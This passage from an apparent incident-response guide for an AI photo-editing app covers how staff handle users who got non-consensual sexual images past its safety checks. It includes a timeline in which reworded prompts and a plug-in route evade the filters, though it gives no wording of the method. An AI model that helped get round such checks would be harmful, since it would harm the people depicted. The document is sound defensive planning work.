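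The Isle of Man centre suggests storing a hashed or redacted prompt when the full text is too sensitive. An investigator can use an ordinary text hash to check whether two instructions are identical, but not to see what the user asked for, so Pellow keeps the full text of every flagged edit.

Only two trained reviewers can open the sexual images. If a person in an image may be a child, the reviewers follow the separate procedure for child sexual abuse material.

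### 8. Contact with victims, the provider, authorities and the public

*Support: measurement for removal from other platforms, judgement for the rest.*

| Contact | When (illustrative) | Message |
|---|---|---|
| The person who reported it | Within an hour | A named contact, what Pellow has removed, what happens next, and a reference number for the police |
| The provider | Within two hours at levels 3 and 4 | The wording, the user codes and a request to keep its logs, but no pictures |
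| Authorities | Immediately if someone is in danger, otherwise the same day | Police for threats or blackmail, the national hotline for images of children; a lawyer checks for other duties |
| The public | At level 4, or when the method is circulating | What Pellow knows, what it has switched off and how to report a picture, with no details of the method |

Removing a picture from Pellow's own servers may be easier than getting copies removed from other platforms. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported 25 for copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. The test covered only one platform, and X may respond faster now that the US 48-hour removal rule has taken effect.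 Platforms that break the rule can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*.

Hindi also quotes Qiwei Li's objection that survivors still have to document and report the images themselves, and start again when the images reappear. Pellow's contact therefore offers to file the requests, with the person's written permission. If she took the original photo, she probably owns the copyright and can also request removal on that basis.

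The logs may show other people who don't know that the pictures exist. Pellow doesn't run face recognition to find them, since that would be a further intrusion and could identify the wrong person. Some may come forward after a public notice, but others will never find out.

### 9. Conditions for restoring the feature

*Support: judgement alone.*

Staff restore a feature only when all four conditions hold (numbers illustrative):

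1. They can explain how the pictures got past the checks, or have blocked every variant they could find.
2. On each route, 300 fresh attempts produce no sexual image, and someone who didn't write the repair makes at least half of them.
3. Nobody has confirmed a new case for 24 hours.
4. The on-call lead and a manager outside the product team both sign.

The feature then returns to 5% of users, to 25% a day later, and to everyone the day after that. CoSAI also recommends restoring service in phases, with leadership approval. Microsoft adds a watch period with written conditions for ending it. Pellow's watch period lasts two weeks and ends only if no case has recurred and blocked attempts have returned to their usual level.

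### 10. Review

*Support: judgement alone.*

Staff hold the review a week after the first report, or within a week of full restoration if the repair takes longer. CoSAI suggests holding the review one to two weeks after an incident is resolved. Staff judge each decision by what people knew at the time. They assign every agreed change an owner and a date, and add the method that got through to the permanent test set.

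### An incident from first report to review

The incident starts on a Thursday evening, when a woman reports that a former colleague has posted a fake nude picture of her on a social network. All times and counts are illustrative.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 20:10 | She fills in the form and uploads the holiday photo that she recognises |
| 20:25 | A reviewer finds the account that used the photo. It made six sexual images, and the checks passed them all. Level 3 |
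| 20:32 | The lead disables two links, pauses the account and blocks the photo |
| 20:40 | A named member of staff writes to the woman and offers to file removal requests |
| 20:55 | A log search finds the same wording in 14 accounts, with 90 sexual images since 07:15 on Wednesday. The lead pauses the accounts and blocks the wording |
| 21:15 | A tester tries 20 rewordings on a photo of a consenting adult colleague, and three work |
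| 21:20 | The lead switches off all edits of photos that show people |
| 21:31 | A test finds that the business plug-in still works. An engineer switches it off at 21:46 |
| 22:00 | Pellow sends the provider the wording and user codes, and asks it to keep its logs |
| Friday 09:30 | A reviewer sees that one person in the images may be under 18. The case becomes level 4, and Pellow reports the image to the hotline |
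| 11:00 | Pellow publishes a short notice |
| Saturday 11:10 | The social network removes the woman's picture |
| 15:00 | Four of 900 attempts get past the first repair, so the feature stays off |
| Monday 10:00 | None of 900 attempts gets past the second repair. Editing returns for 5% of users |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Editing returns for everyone, and the two-week watch begins |
| Thursday 14:00 | Staff hold the review |

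The review finds that the plug-in was missing from the engineers' list of routes and that the shutdown blocked more than 300,000 harmless edits, many of them to backgrounds. Engineers agree to build a narrower switch that lets users change the background while leaving every pixel of the person untouched.

### Deciding before the facts are in

At 21:20, the lead knew that some rewordings still worked but didn't know whether users were sharing the method. Step 5, blocking changes to bodies and clothes, wouldn't help because it relied on the check that had just failed. Step 6 needed only software that could tell whether a photo showed a person. The lead could take Step 6 or wait until 09:00, when more engineers would be at work.

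| Choice (all estimates illustrative) | If the method is spreading | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off overnight | Almost no new images; about 30,000 harmless edits delayed | The same delay, to prevent about 10 images |
| Wait until morning | About 400 new sexual images of real people | About 10 new images |

The lead put the chance that the method was spreading at one in five, so waiting would lead to an average of 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 10 = 88 images. Switching off would delay about 340 harmless edits for each image it prevented, which the lead considered worthwhile.

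Someone who thought one sexual image was as bad as 1,000 delayed edits would switch off if the chance of spread was above about 5%, while someone who thought it was only as bad as 100 would wait unless the chance was above 74%. Senior staff should debate how to weigh these harms before an incident, when they have time.

Only six people tried the method overnight, so it probably wasn't spreading. The lead's decision was still right on the evidence available at 21:20, and the review shouldn't make the next lead slower to act.

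### Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident in their usual roles. A facilitator hands out "injects", prepared messages that move the story on. Pellow's exercise takes two hours and includes the lead, the deputy, an engineer, a support agent, a lawyer and someone from communications. The injects are:

1. A report arrives without a link.
2. The lead's phone is off.
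3. The head of product asks to keep editing on until a sale ends at midnight.
4. The plug-in still works after the shutdown.
5. A reviewer thinks one person in the pictures may be 15.
6. A suspended customer says that someone stole her password.

The facilitator describes the sexual images in words so that nobody has to look at them. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) warns that a discussion exercise loses value without a facilitator to bring out disagreement and slow down an early consensus. At Pellow, everyone writes down a decision before anyone speaks, and an observer records how long each decision takes and what information was missing.

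The best evidence on whether exercises help comes from hospitals. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, nearly all of them to the Manchester Arena bombing. Two large exercises had taken place in Manchester about two months before the bombing. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't, but the two groups rated their own performance about equally.

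Of the 13 respondents who had attended the tabletop exercise, five (38%) said it had made a difference to their response. Of the 28 who had attended the live exercise, in which staff practised in real time, 24 (86%) said the same. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the tabletop was mainly for commanders and some people attended both. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" of a better response, but that overstates what a small survey of people's own impressions can show. The interviews are more persuasive on particular points. Staff described fixing a problem with blood supplies after the exercise, and one person panicked on the night until they found their action card. Pellow therefore gives each on-call employee a one-page card.

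Other evidence is weaker:

- Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing. Six evaluated the exercise itself, and none of those reported using a specific research method.
- Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".
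- In *EduSOC* (2026), a simulated security incident raised 50 students' average knowledge score from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10. Most of the gain was among postgraduate security students, and a knowledge test can't show that anyone would handle a real incident better.
- Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that rehearse regularly are 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event. Practising what to do after a break-in shouldn't do much to prevent one, so careful companies may simply rehearse more. Marsh also sells risk advice.

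A two-hour tabletop exercise is worthwhile if it reveals a missing phone number or a route that nobody listed, but it doesn't prove that the plan works. Pellow also needs live drills, in which engineers switch off editing on all three routes for five minutes on a quiet night and time themselves. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises every quarter, and Microsoft recommends at least one AI scenario a year. Pellow holds two tabletops a year and a live drill every quarter, because the Manchester staff valued having practised recently.

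### Measures of success

| Measure | How Pellow counts it | Target (illustrative) | Result in the example (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful image to confirmation by staff | 24 hours | 37 hours 10 minutes |
| Time to contain | From the first report until the method fails on every route | 2 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Recurrence | Share of closed incidents in which the same method, photo or user gets through again within 90 days | Under 10% | Not yet known |
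| Wrongful actions against users | Share of paused accounts that a second reviewer clears | Under 5% | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Time until victims get help | From a person's report to a useful human reply, and to removal of the public copy | 1 hour; 48 hours | 30 minutes; 39 hours |

One of the two cleared users had typed the same words about a marble statue, and the other's account had been stolen. Pellow counts harmless edits lost in a shutdown separately from containment time, because a lead could otherwise get an excellent containment time by switching everything off at every alarm.

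Time to detect includes only the incidents that Pellow eventually finds. If a better search uncovers a case from last year, the average gets worse even though the company has improved. With only a few incidents a year, listing each one is better than reporting an average.

Low recurrence at Pellow may also mean that offenders have moved to another tool. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that such material persists despite new rules and the loss of platforms. After 30 and 90 days, staff therefore ask each person who reported a picture whether it has reappeared anywhere.

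### What a five-person company can drop

A five-person company can manage with two severity levels, distinguished by whether anyone has received a sexual image. It can drop the daily sample, the staged return of features and the prepared press statements. It can also replace the formal tabletop exercise with a half-hour discussion of an incident, and the table of measures with a dated list of incidents.

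It can't drop the following:

- checks on finished pictures, which it has tested itself even if the provider supplies them;
- a switch that turns off edits of people on every route, and two people who can use it;
- a reporting form that works without an account, and a person who answers it, including at weekends;
- saved records of flagged edits;
- the provider's emergency contact;
- the procedure for images of children.

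The EU ban applies to companies of every size, but the maximum fine is lower for those with lower turnover. For example, a company with €500,000 in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of €35,000.

Weekend cover is the hardest item for so few people. Two of them can take turns, and software can switch off edits of people if a report goes unopened for two hours (also illustrative). Someone could abuse this by sending false reports, but for a small app, losing the feature for a Sunday does less harm than leaving it running unattended. A company that can't arrange this should sell the app without edits of people.
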